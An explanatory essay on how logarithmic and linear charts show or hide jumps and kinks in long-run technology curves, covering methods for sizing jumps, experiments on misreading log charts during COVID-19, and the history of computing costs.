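# Jumps and Smoothness in Long-Run Technology Curves: What Logarithmic Charts Show and Hide

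## What a logarithmic axis does to a curve, and what counts as a jump

A long-run technology curve plots performance or cost over decades or centuries. The metric on its vertical axis might be calculations per dollar, the price of sequencing a genome or the speed of an Atlantic crossing. Historians and economists use these curves to compare periods, and forecasters extend them into the future. All of them want to know whether progress came steadily or in sudden jumps.

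Many of these metrics have grown by factors of thousands or millions, so charts of them usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which growth by a constant percentage a year is a straight line. The choice of axis changes how large a sudden advance looks, and sometimes whether a reader can see it. Calculating the size of the advance in years of ordinary progress can give a very different impression from the chart.

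### The two axes

Equal distances on an ordinary (linear) axis represent equal additions, as in 1, 2, 3, while on a logarithmic axis they represent equal multiplications, as in 1, 10, 100. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the exponent to which 10 must be raised to give that number, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and the logarithm of 3 is about 0.477. A logarithmic axis places each value at a height proportional to its logarithm. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so tripling any value adds about 0.477 to its logarithm, and the distance from 1 to 3 is the same as from 1,000 to 3,000.

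A metric that grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year, climbs the same distance every year on a logarithmic axis. Its curve is a straight line, and faster growth makes the line steeper. CORE Econ's *Unit 9 Uneven development on a global scale*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, plots income per head in South Korea, China and India since 1960 on both kinds of axis. On the ordinary axis, the three countries' lines start almost on top of one another. The logarithmic axis (economists often call it a ratio scale) shows that South Korea began about 30% ahead of India and 45% ahead of China. It also lets a reader see when China's growth sped up or slowed, which the upward curve on the ordinary axis obscures.

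The usual measure of the line's slope is the logarithmic growth rate, *g*: the yearly change in the metric's natural logarithm. The natural logarithm, written ln, has the number *e* (about 2.718) as its base in place of 10. A metric that starts at *y*₀ and grows at the rate *g* has, after *t* years, the value

*y* = *y*₀ × *e*^(*gt*), which is the same as ln *y* = ln *y*₀ + *gt*.

For slow growth, *g* is nearly the ordinary percentage rate. Growth of 2% a year, for example, is a logarithmic rate of 0.0198. The difference widens as growth quickens, and doubling every year, which is 100% growth, is a rate of 0.693. The economist William Nordhaus uses logarithmic rates throughout his history of computing costs, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), partly because they treat rises and falls alike. He explains that halving every year is a rate of −0.693, the negative of the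 rate for doubling, whereas the percentages would be −50 and +100. This helps when one chart shows performance rising and another shows cost falling.

The doubling time is ln 2 divided by *g*, or 0.693/*g*. At 20% a year, *g* is 0.182 and the doubling time is 3.8 years. The rule of 70, a common shortcut, divides 70 by the percentage growth rate. It works well at 2% (35 years) and less well at 20%, where it gives 3.5 years. It also assumes steady growth. China's income per head grew by an average of 4.52% a year between 1960 and 2010, which implies a doubling every 15.5 years, but CORE Econ shows that the first doubling took 22 years and the next one 13. An average rate between two dates is the slope of a straight line from one to the other, so it doesn't show how growth varied in between.

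### Jumps, kinks and noise

A jump is a sudden change in the level of a metric, well beyond what its past trend predicted. On a logarithmic axis, the line breaks off and resumes higher up, perhaps at its old slope. A kink is a lasting change in the growth rate, so the line bends without breaking. After a one-off tripling, a metric that returns to its old growth rate stays at three times its old path. If growth instead rises from 20% to 30% a year, the change is hard to notice in the first year, but the metric reaches three times its old path after about 14 years and nine times after about 27.

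Much of the literature uses "discontinuity" for either a jump in level or a change in the growth rate. Nordhaus applies the word to what happened to computing around the Second World War, which in his data is chiefly a change in the growth rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), which reports on a survey that used years of past progress as its measure, keeps the word for jumps in level and discusses changes in the growth rate separately. A reader of both could easily mistake this difference in terminology for a disagreement about facts.

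Econometricians have a sharper vocabulary for this. In a well-known analysis of US economic data, Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, treated the crash of 1929 as a sudden change in level and the slowdown after the oil shock of 1973 as a change in slope. The standard way to estimate the two separately is segmented regression. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a paper on learning losses during the COVID-19 school closures, gives it in this form:

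*Y* = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*X* + β₃*TX* + error.

Here *T* is time measured from the event, and *X* is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The slope before the event is β₁, the step is β₂, and the change in slope is β₃. If *Y* is the natural logarithm of a technology metric, the metric grew at a logarithmic rate of β₁ before the event, jumped by a factor of *e*^β₂, and grew at a rate of β₁ + β₃ afterwards.

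The method needs at least two measurements on each side of the event, because a single point has no slope. With only two on each side, the scatter can't be estimated, since four coefficients fit four points perfectly. So when a new record has just appeared, the curve alone can't show whether it is a jump, the start of a kink or a fluke.

Recent work on AI includes examples of both breaks. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes a kink, a decline that became about seven times steeper early in 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports both a jump and a kink on three of its four metrics.

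Finally, an apparent jump may be noise, which is hard to rule out even when the chart looks clean. Nordhaus found that estimates of the performance of early calculating machines differ by as much as a factor of three, so an apparent tripling among machines from before 1945 may be only measurement error. Real fluctuations are a deeper problem. Some series return to a stable trend after each disturbance, but others shift permanently every time, and a jump in those is only a larger version of their usual changes.

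Perron showed that standard tests cannot distinguish a wandering series from a stable trend with a single break. Once he allowed for a break in 1929, he could reject the hypothesis of wandering for 11 of 14 long economic series. His conclusion depends on the assumption, which he states openly, that the crash came from outside the ordinary fluctuations. Anyone who singles out one invention as the break in a technology curve makes a similar assumption, usually without stating it.

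### How large a jump looks

Suppose that a jump multiplies a metric by a factor *J*, on a chart whose logarithmic axis spans *D* powers of ten. The share of the chart's height that the jump takes up is

log₁₀(*J*) / *D*.

The height of a jump on a logarithmic axis doesn't depend on when the jump happens, but on an ordinary axis the date matters a great deal. Suppose a metric starts at 1 and grows by 20% a year for 40 years, with a single tripling at some point. It ends at about 4,409 whenever the tripling comes. A logarithmic axis from 1 to 4,409 spans 3.64 powers of ten, and a tripling spans 0.477 of a power of ten, so it takes up 13% of the height. The table compares this with an ordinary axis that runs from zero to the same final value.

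| Year of the trebling | Level before and after | Share of height, ordinary axis | Share of height, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 to 18.6 | 0.3% | 13% |
| 20 | 38 to 115 | 1.7% | 13% |
| 30 | 237 to 712 | 11% | 13% |
| 40 | 1,470 to 4,409 | 67% | 13% |

On an ordinary axis, a jump that multiplies the metric by *J* takes up a share (1 − 1/*J*) × *e*^(−*gs*) of the curve's final height, where *g* is the continuous annual growth rate and *s* is the number of years of growth after the jump. Each further doubling of the metric halves the visible height of everything that came before. On most charts, a trebling in year 20 is no thicker than a pencil line, although it is proportionally as large as a trebling in year 40. A large later jump also shrinks earlier ones. Grace notes that on a chart of transatlantic message speeds that extends to the second telegraph cable, of 1866, the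 big jump from the first cable, of 1858, is "now almost invisible".

An ordinary axis can also make steady growth look as if it has a kink. Suppose the invented series had no trebling and simply grew by 20% a year. The last 3.8 years would take up half of the chart's height, so the curve would look flat for decades and then seem to take off. Redrawing the chart ten years later would move the apparent take-off ten years later too.

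The logarithmic axis has the opposite fault. A trebling in year 40 adds about 2,940 units, twice as much as the metric gained in the whole of the previous 40 years, and the chart gives it 13% of its height. For a question about rates of improvement, that is a fair picture. It is a poor one for a question about quantities, such as how much more computing the world can now do, because there the late trebling outweighs all the history before it. (How often readers mistake one kind of picture for the other is a matter for experiment.)

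### How large a jump is in years

Measuring a jump in years of past progress avoids the drawing altogether. The size in years is the time that the old trend would have needed to make the same gain, less the time that actually passed. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, from a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a simple case. A metric stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress, and it took 5, so the size of the jump is 95 years. In general, on a linear trend,

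size in years = gain / yearly slope − years elapsed,

and on an exponential trend with the logarithmic growth rate *g*,

size in years = ln(*J*) / *g* − years elapsed,

where *J* is now the ratio of the new value to the last one. For an instantaneous trebling at 20% growth a year, this is 1.099/0.182, or about 6 years. Measurements a year apart lead to the same answer: the ratio is then 3.6, because it includes a year of normal growth, and it is worth 7 years, less the one that passed.

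The same trebling equals about 55 years of progress in a field that improves by 2% a year. AI Impacts reports jumps of more than ten years, and passing that threshold takes a larger advance in a fast-improving field than in a slow one. The last column of the table gives the factor that a sudden advance needs to reach ten years.

| Growth a year | Logarithmic growth rate | Doubling time | Size of a trebling | Factor for a ten-year jump |
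|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 35 years | 55 years | 1.2 |
| 20% | 0.182 | 3.8 years | 6.0 years | 6.2 |
| 41% | 0.347 | 2 years | 3.2 years | 32 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 1 year | 1.6 years | 1,024 |

In a slow field, an improvement of a little over a fifth is enough to count as a jump, while a metric that doubles every year would have to improve a thousandfold at once. A list of jumps based on this yardstick will therefore tend to consist mostly of slow-moving technologies, and the absence of a fast-moving one is weak evidence that nothing dramatic happened there.

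The result also depends on the trend that the analyst assumes. If a metric rises from 10 to 20 in ten years and then leaps to 60, the leap equals 40 years of progress on a linear trend of one unit a year, but only about 16 years on an exponential trend that doubles every ten years. Two data points are not enough to tell which trend is right. AI Impacts treats a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and leans towards exponential when in doubt. Other curve shapes can change the result even more. Grace estimates that the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of 1858, was some 400 years ahead of the usual trends in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date, which fit the earlier ships better.

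If a metric stays flat for a century and then makes the whole century's expected progress in a day, the jump's size in years is zero, because the elapsed time is subtracted. This is common in record series, which give the best performance so far and stay flat between records. Such a series looks like a staircase on both linear and logarithmic axes, even though every step may be exactly on trend.

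Kinks, however, can be mistaken for jumps. Suppose a metric's growth rate rises permanently from 2% to 20% a year, and the next measurement comes ten years later. The metric has grown 6.2-fold, which would have taken 92 years on the old trend, so the formula reports a jump of 82 years even though the metric rose smoothly. To reduce this problem, AI Impacts generally starts a new, faster trend at the third point when growth seems to have shifted. A researcher also judges whether each apparent jump clearly departs from an established trend, and only those that do count as "robust". This is sensible given how noisy the data are, but it means the final count of jumps depends on judgment as well as the formula.

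### Other choices that smooth a chart

When data points are sparse, a jump looks like a slope. If the trebling in the invented series happens in year 20 and a historian has one figure for each decade, a line through the points shows a single decade of growth at 34% a year between stretches at 20%. Conversely, when the exact date of an advance is unknown, AI Impacts assigns it the later of the two dates that bracket it, which can make a gradual improvement look abrupt.

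Averages over a period blur a series in much the same way. Nordhaus summarises computing by the median machine of each period, mostly decades, and a median does not show what a single machine did in a single year. To fill the gaps between records, an analyst can carry each record forward as a flat line until it is beaten, or join the records with sloped lines, which removes the steps. Epoch AI ran its analysis both ways, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress, and reached the same broad conclusions.

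A very long span may smooth a curve more than anything else does, because *D* is in the denominator of the formula for visible height. Nordhaus's charts of computing power and its price each cover 15 powers of ten, so a trebling takes up 3% of the height and even a tenfold jump takes up less than 7%. On a printed figure 15 centimetres tall, the trebling is about 5 millimetres high, and the earliest points may be wrong by that much.

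## Experiments on how people read logarithmic charts

During the COVID-19 pandemic, newspapers printed charts with ordinary and logarithmic axes every day, and researchers tested how well readers understood them. In most experiments, one group saw data on an ordinary axis and another saw the same data on a logarithmic one. The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the experiments set different tasks. People read amounts much more accurately on an ordinary axis. When they extend a curve into the future, a logarithmic axis sometimes greatly reduces their errors and sometimes increases them. It has small and uneven effects on their opinions.

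### Exponential growth bias

The standard argument for a logarithmic axis starts from exponential growth bias, the habit of underestimating compound growth. Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first psychological experiment on it in 1975, in which people had to continue a series that grew exponentially. A follow-up, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, sums up their results in a simple model. If the true series grows by a factor of *e*^*b* at each step, people continue it as though the factor were

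*α* × *e*^(*βb*),

where *α* is 1 or a little more and *β* is typically below 0.2. Take *α* as 1 and *β* as 0.2. Someone who has watched a quantity double at every step then expects it to grow by only about 15% a step. Five steps later they expect it to have doubled, when in fact it has grown 32-fold. As the follow-up's title indicates, a longer run of data doesn't cure the problem.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people grossly underestimated exponential growth from both numbers and graphs, but did so considerably less when the series fell instead of rising. An analyst can plot the same progress in computing as calculations per dollar, which rise, or as dollars per calculation, which fall. Readers may well judge the falling version more accurately.

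Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, describes a classic early experiment, from some 45 years before the pandemic, as flawed research that scientists nevertheless cited more and more. But the bias also appeared in a later study, *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, in which participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020. Their average guesses rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

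People are much better at extending straight lines than exponential curves. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extrapolate linear and exponential trends in scatterplots, and found that linear extrapolation was precise and largely unbiased. A logarithmic axis turns exponential growth into a straight line, so it should make the growth easier to extrapolate. But readers then have to convert a height on the chart back into a number, and many get that wrong.

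### Reading amounts off the chart

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) ran the largest test of this, reported in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*. In April 2020 they showed 2,074 US residents the country's cumulative COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic axis, and asked whether deaths had risen more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. They also asked a similar question about an invented infection and requested a forecast for a week ahead. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) gave a wider range of tasks to 95 students in Vilnius, about half of them in computer science and half in foreign languages. Their charts showed invented daily case numbers for three countries.

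| Group and task | Correct, ordinary axis | Correct, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| US residents: period in which deaths rose more | 84% | 41% |
| US residents: similar question, invented infection | 92% | 10% |
| Students: number of cases on a given day | 86% | 42% |
| Students: period in which cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Students: change in the gap between two countries | 93% | 54% |
| Students: which of two countries a third will resemble | 60% | 96% |
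| US residents: forecast within a statistical model's 95% range | 41% | 30% |

(The figures for the invented infection and for the US forecasts come from converting the study's regression coefficients into percentages.)

People who answered wrongly tended to read the logarithmic axis as if it were linear. The US death curve was flattening on the logarithmic axis, so the earlier period had the taller rise even though more people died in the later one. Anyone who chose the earlier period had compared proportions, which the chart displays, but the question was about amounts. In Vilnius, 52% of the students with a logarithmic chart mistook two rises of equal height for equal increases. Many also read a point halfway between the labels for 100 and 1,000 as 500, although its value was about 300.

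Readers don't seem to notice these mistakes. In *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Romano and colleagues reported that both groups were about equally confident in their answers. A reader pointed out that the logarithmic chart had no marks between 10,000 and 100,000, the range that mattered most, whereas the linear one had a mark every 10,000. In reply, Romano and colleagues conceded that other questions or a better-drawn logarithmic chart might have produced a different result.

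The computer science students, who had more mathematical training, were more confident than the language students but at first no more accurate. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues then showed everyone two slides of explanation and repeated the questions, using charts with extra labels and gridlines. Among students with a logarithmic chart, correct readings of the daily case number rose from 35% to 89% for computer science students, but only from 50% to 58% for language students. No group repeated the test without the explanation, and the charts also changed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the explanation and how much from the better labels.

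Working scientists also have trouble with logarithmic charts. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, found a logarithmic axis in 22% of the papers that the journal *Ecology* published in 2015. They surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America, nearly 1,000 of whom replied, and these ecologists interpreted graphs more accurately when the axes were linear. However, according to *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation*, an account of how the survey came about, the survey had no room for charts with only one logarithmic axis and instead tested charts with two. A straight line on such a chart represents a power law, so these charts are probably harder to read than a technology curve with years on a linear horizontal axis.

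Comparing growth rates should be the task best suited to a logarithmic axis, since a steeper line means faster growth. Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, asked 384 online workers to rank three countries by how soon their cases would double. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two axes. The Vilnius students did far better with the logarithmic axis on a related question, whether cases in one country would grow like those in a large outbreak or a small one. That question had only two possible answers, and the slopes on the logarithmic chart pointed clearly to one. On present evidence, lay readers get some of the benefit that economists see in a logarithmic scale, but not reliably.

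### Extending the curve

The best result for the logarithmic axis comes from Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*. They showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented epidemics and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. Daily growth started at 100% in every epidemic and slowed continuously to between 22% and 29% by day 30, with averages of 31% to 38%. Every volunteer saw each curve on both linear and logarithmic axes, with the top of the axis at 1,000 cases, which fitted the data, and at 10,000.

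At an average growth of 31%, estimates from the logarithmic charts were close to the correct figure, while those from the ordinary charts were clearly too low. The logarithmic axis was still better at 34%. At faster rates, it reliably beat only the ordinary axis that ran to 10,000, on which the early growth was hard to see. An ordinary axis whose range fitted the data did nearly as well, but no ordinary axis can show both ends of a long technology curve clearly.

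People may also overestimate when they read a logarithmic chart. The Vilnius students were asked for the number of cases on day 10, and the correct answer was 640. With an ordinary chart, languages students gave an average estimate of 282 and computer science students 414. Students with a logarithmic chart guessed too high. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues note that Ciccione and colleagues had seen the same overestimation when the points followed an exponential curve without noise. The US residents in Romano and colleagues' study overestimated with both charts, forecasting an average of 71,250 deaths with the logarithmic chart and 63,429 with the ordinary one, against an actual total of 54,256. By then US deaths were no longer growing exponentially, so there was little exponential growth to underestimate.

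Ryan and Evers reported less accurate forecasts with a logarithmic axis, but this part of their evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies. In one study, 266 online workers forecast real case numbers for four countries up to ten days ahead. In another, 403 workers did the same for an invented country whose cases followed a known exponential curve. The average error was larger with the logarithmic axis in both studies, but the tests that Ryan and Evers had registered in advance showed no significant difference in either. They argue that those tests left extreme answers in the data and made poor use of repeated measurements. Their argument is reasonable, but an analysis chosen afterwards deserves less trust.

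Larger errors appeared again when 891 people made three-day forecasts for four countries. The direction of the errors was inconsistent, as the logarithmic axis made overestimates more common with the real case numbers and less common with the invented ones. The guesses may therefore scatter more widely because some people misread the scale. Hutzler and colleagues had explained logarithmic scales to their volunteers beforehand, which could be why their results were much more favourable, but none of these experiments directly compared briefed with unbriefed forecasters.

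### Worry and support for policy

Many of the pandemic studies also tested whether the axis changed people's opinions. In one of Ryan and Evers's studies, with 265 people, those who saw a linear axis rated the growth of the epidemic at 5.3 on a seven-point scale, against 4.48 for those who saw a logarithmic one. The gap was smaller for danger (5.85 against 5.67) and for the need for strict policies (5.42 against 5.16). Ratings were also lower with the logarithmic axis in their study of 891 people. In a further study, a video of 1 minute 45 seconds about the two scales reduced but did not remove the effect on growth and danger ratings.

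Romano and colleagues' results on policy are harder to interpret. When they compared their two groups without adjustment, the axis made no significant difference to support for closing businesses, the preferred reopening date, intended mask use or support for a tax to pay for masks. After they adjusted for other variables, people who saw the ordinary chart wanted businesses to stay shut about 15 days longer but supported closing them less strongly. However, the adjustment included people's answers to the comprehension questions, which depended on the axis. Adjusting for something that the treatment has changed can create a difference where there was none, so the unadjusted comparison is more reliable.

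Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) also found a null result in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*. They randomly assigned 2,500 Canadians to see an ordinary chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart. Support for staying at home was essentially the same in all three groups, as were expectations about when people would return to work. Sevi and colleagues suggest that Canadians had already made up their minds, or had already seen plenty of such charts. In addition, 54% of respondents gave the highest possible score for support, which left little room for any chart to raise it. The survey did not measure how well people understood the charts, so it does not contradict the finding that many misread them.

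### What carries over to technology

Misreading of amounts is the finding most likely to apply to technology curves. It occurred with invented data as well as real death counts, and among scientists as well as the general public, so it probably has more to do with the axis than with the epidemic. The errors could be larger on technology charts, which often cover more powers of ten and label fewer of them. If the labels are 100 and 1,000, a reader who treats the axis as linear misreads the halfway point by a factor of less than two. If the labels are 1 and 1,000, the halfway point is about 32, and the same reader takes it for about 500. This reader would also think that an early tripling and a late one had added the same amount.

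The extrapolation results are less certain to apply to technology charts. A metric that doubles every two years grows by 41% a year, so on a yearly chart its growth per step is only a little above the average daily rates that Hutzler and colleagues used. But the experimenters had generated the continuation of each curve, so there was a correct answer. A technology trend may bend or break. A straight line on a logarithmic axis could plausibly make readers too sure that the trend will continue, but these experiments offer no evidence either way. The findings on danger and lockdowns are an even weaker guide, because people care about infections and computer chip prices for different reasons.

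None of these studies asked people to find a jump or a kink, or to estimate its size. Ryan and Evers came closest by comparing countries whose curves were straight on a logarithmic axis with countries whose curves were levelling off. People gave the second group lower growth and danger ratings, so they did respond to the bend, but those countries also had their outbreaks under better control. The experiments also used fairly smooth curves of cases or deaths. A record series has flat stretches and sudden steps, which might make it easier or harder to misread. An experimenter could test this by showing people the same record series on linear and logarithmic axes.

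## The cost of computing from hand calculation to modern chips

Computing has improved by a factor of several trillion since 1850, but people still disagree about the shape of the curve. Nordhaus, whose series runs from pencil-and-paper arithmetic to the computers of 2006, found a sharp break around the Second World War. Others have plotted much the same history and seen one smooth curve that keeps getting steeper. The two readings are nearly the same for the decades after the war but differ over a few machines built before it. They also have different implications for the years after 2000.

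### Comparing a clerk with a computer

Nordhaus found usable price and performance figures for 253 devices. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. In 1909 the calculator maker Burroughs reported that a clerk with one of its machines added a column of figures in a sixth of the time it took by hand. The abacus is harder to rate because its speed depends on the user's skill. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion finished the addition tasks in an average of 75 seconds, against 120 for the US Army's best electric calculator operator. Nordhaus rates the champion at about 4.5 units and a holder of the lowest Japanese abacus licence at 1.1.

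No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus built a chained index. He rated the earliest devices by how fast they could add. A formula by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, links addition speed to later measures:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8].

The top line approximates the information each operation handles, and the bottom line is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For machines from the war to about 1975, Nordhaus used a similar formula by Kenneth Knight of RAND, which also counts time spent on input and output. For recent machines he relied on benchmark tests, in which every computer runs the same set of programs. The best known are from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), and their 2000 version included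 programs for chess, face recognition and particle physics.

An index with this many links could accumulate large errors over 150 years. As a check, Nordhaus had a personal computer do 1 trillion additions, which took 315 seconds, and 100 billion multiplications, which took 60 seconds. By Moravec's formula, these times made the machine 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as powerful as hand calculation, compared with 4.1 × 10¹¹ in the chained index. The 15% gap amounts to less than 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. The check covers only arithmetic and only the two ends of the chain, so it would miss errors in the middle that cancel out. Nordhaus thinks the index, if anything, understates progress, because no early calculator could have run the modern tests.

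AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* notes that the vertical axis in a 2001 version of Nordhaus's cost chart seems to be wrong by about seven powers of ten. On a logarithmic axis, such an error in the units would shift the whole curve up or down without changing its slopes or breaks.

### What one average hides

Between 1850 and 2006, computing power grew about 2 trillion-fold, a logarithmic rate of 18.3% a year. The cost of a unit of computing power, after inflation, fell by a factor of 7.1 trillion, or 19.1% a year. The decline was far from steady, but its average rate is equivalent to the cost halving every 3.6 years throughout the period.

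To find the rate in each period, Nordhaus used a spline regression, which fits a chain of straight lines to the logarithm of cost:

ln(cost) = *a* + *b* × year + *c*₁ × *D*₁₉₄₅ + *c*₂ × *D*₁₉₅₅ + … + error.

Each *D* is zero until its starting year and then equals the number of years since. The slope is therefore *b* before 1945 and *b* + *c*₁ in the next decade, and each further coefficient changes it again. Nordhaus estimated *b* at −0.006 and *c*₁ at −0.445, which gives a fall of 45.1% a year from 1945 to 1955.

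| Period | Yearly fall in real cost (logarithmic rate) | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 116 years |
| 1945–55 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 74.3% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

On these estimates, about 2% of the drop on a logarithmic chart came in the 95 years before 1945 and the other 98% in the 61 years after it. No period in the table matches the average of 19.1%, although 1975–85 comes close. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown in those years. He also could not date it firmly, because a comparison of the median machines of each decade puts it somewhat earlier.

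Nordhaus set the joints of the spline at ten-year intervals, so the table can't show whether progress sped up in 1985 or a few years earlier or later. But he used the data to date the wartime break, with a Chow test, which compares one set of coefficients for the whole series with separate sets before and after a given year. Of all the possible years, 1944 gave the best fit, but the years around it fit almost as well.

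### Whether 1944 was a jump or a kink

The spline can't settle this question because its straight pieces have to meet, so a sudden change in level would show up as an unusually steep slope nearby. Nordhaus's medians for each period are rougher but don't have this constraint. The table applies the formula for size in years to four of his metrics. The sizes allow for the gap between the two medians, which his growth rates imply is about 24 years.

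| Metric | Median, 1900–39 | Median, 1940–49 | Factor | Earlier growth a year | Size in years | Share of a chart with 15 powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (units) | 17.8 | 1,670 | 94 | 2.4% | 165 | 13% |
| Cost per million units | $91.60 | $25.70 | 3.6 | 1.1% | 92 | 4% |
| Cycles per second | 0.75 | 25,000 | 33,000 | 3.1% | 312 | 30% |
| Fast memory (bits) | 266 | 3,710 | 14 | 6.1% | 19 | 8% |

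Computing power rose by as much as it would have in about 190 years at its earlier rate, or 165 years after subtracting the time that elapsed. This rise takes up about an eighth of the height of Nordhaus's chart. The fall in cost equalled 92 years of progress and would be easy to overlook.

A kink could produce these figures without a jump if the faster growth began early enough. Median power grew by about 47% a year after the 1940s. At that rate, faster growth alone would have needed nearly nine years to reach the median power of 1940s machines, but a break in 1944 leaves at most five years before the decade ends. Even if the early estimates were wrong by a factor of three in the direction that favors a kink, growth would still have needed more than six years. By contrast, less than three years at the post-war rate would explain the whole fall in cost. The most likely reading is a jump in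 power and a kink in cost.

Electronics explains the difference. Koomey, Berard and colleagues, in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (2011), put machines with mechanical relays three orders of magnitude below ENIAC, the electronic computer that the US War Department unveiled in February 1946. The relay machines in Nordhaus's data date from 1939 to 1944, so the thousandfold gain took only a few years. But the new machines also cost far more to own and run, roughly 26 times as much if the median machine was 94 times as powerful and its cost per calculation only 3.6 times lower.

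These estimates rest on thin data. Nordhaus and his assistant gathered performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered only 12 of them reasonably reliable. The published medians also appear to contain misprints. The table gives the 1950s cost as $76.40 per million units, which would make computing three times as expensive as in the 1940s, but the published growth rates imply about $0.76. The labour cost for the 1980s also looks ten times too high.

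### The same history as one smooth curve

Moravec drew the best-known version of the smooth curve, which covers 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) describes a thousandfold gain over hand methods between 1900 and 1940, a millionfold gain between 1940 and 1980, and even faster growth since. The first two gains are logarithmic rates of 17% and 35% a year. According to a chapter summary from the same book, *Power and Presence*, computing power doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s, a rate of 69% a year. The rate doubles from one era to the next, and the curve bends upwards without a break.

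Nordhaus found almost the same for the postwar years, estimating that cost fell by 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64% a year afterwards. He and Moravec disagree about the prewar years, for which Moravec estimates a thousandfold gain and Nordhaus "perhaps a factor of 10". The difference greatly affects the size of the break. At the faster prewar rate, 17% a year, the 94-fold rise in median power would have taken 26 years. It took 24, so the jump shrinks from 165 years to about two.

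Nordhaus has the better evidence. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier draft of his study, credits Moravec with the idea but reports that Moravec's data had little documentation and some errors, so Nordhaus checked them all against original sources. Comparing the clerk with the Burroughs machine also suggests a modest gain. Part of the gap may come from the choice of end date, since the first relay machines appeared just before 1940 and a curve that ends with one of them will look steeper. That would move the break a few years earlier but not remove it.

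The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil attributes the smooth curve to what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In an essay on this law, he describes the shrinking of transistors on chips as the fifth technology to sustain exponential growth in computing, after earlier ones such as relays and vacuum tubes. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, fits a double exponential to the calculations per second that $1,000 could buy during the twentieth century. The growth rate of such a curve itself grows exponentially. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critical history of such predictions, explains that Kurzweil expects each technology to follow an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. He expects a new technology to then take over on a steeper S-curve, so that the series as a whole never slows.

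*Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) goes further and argues that neither the Great Depression nor the world wars made a meaningful difference to the long-term curve. Nordhaus's data are evidence against this, since the break falls in the middle of a world war. The claim can still look true on a chart that spans 15 or more powers of ten, because at that scale it is easy to mistake a scatter of early machines with a bend in the middle for a gentle curve.

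### A statistical contest between the two readings

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, put the question to a formal test. They took six series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century, and kept only the records. To each they fitted a family of curves with a shape parameter λ:

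*y* = (1 + λ(*α* + *βt*))^(1/λ).

When λ is zero, the curve is an ordinary exponential. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, and the curve goes to infinity at a fixed date. Nagy and colleagues found λ to be significantly below zero in all six cases, so a plain exponential doesn't fit. They do not take the infinity literally, since no machine can be infinitely fast, and the implied dates were too uncertain to be meaningful.

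They then fitted Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of exponentials joined at a kink, whose date they estimated from the data. They compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that favours a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The kinked curve scored better than the smooth hyperbolic one on five of the six series, while the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbolic one on four. But the margins were so small that Nagy and colleagues declined to say which curve was best. The curves nearly coincide over the period covered by the data and diverge only when extended into the future.

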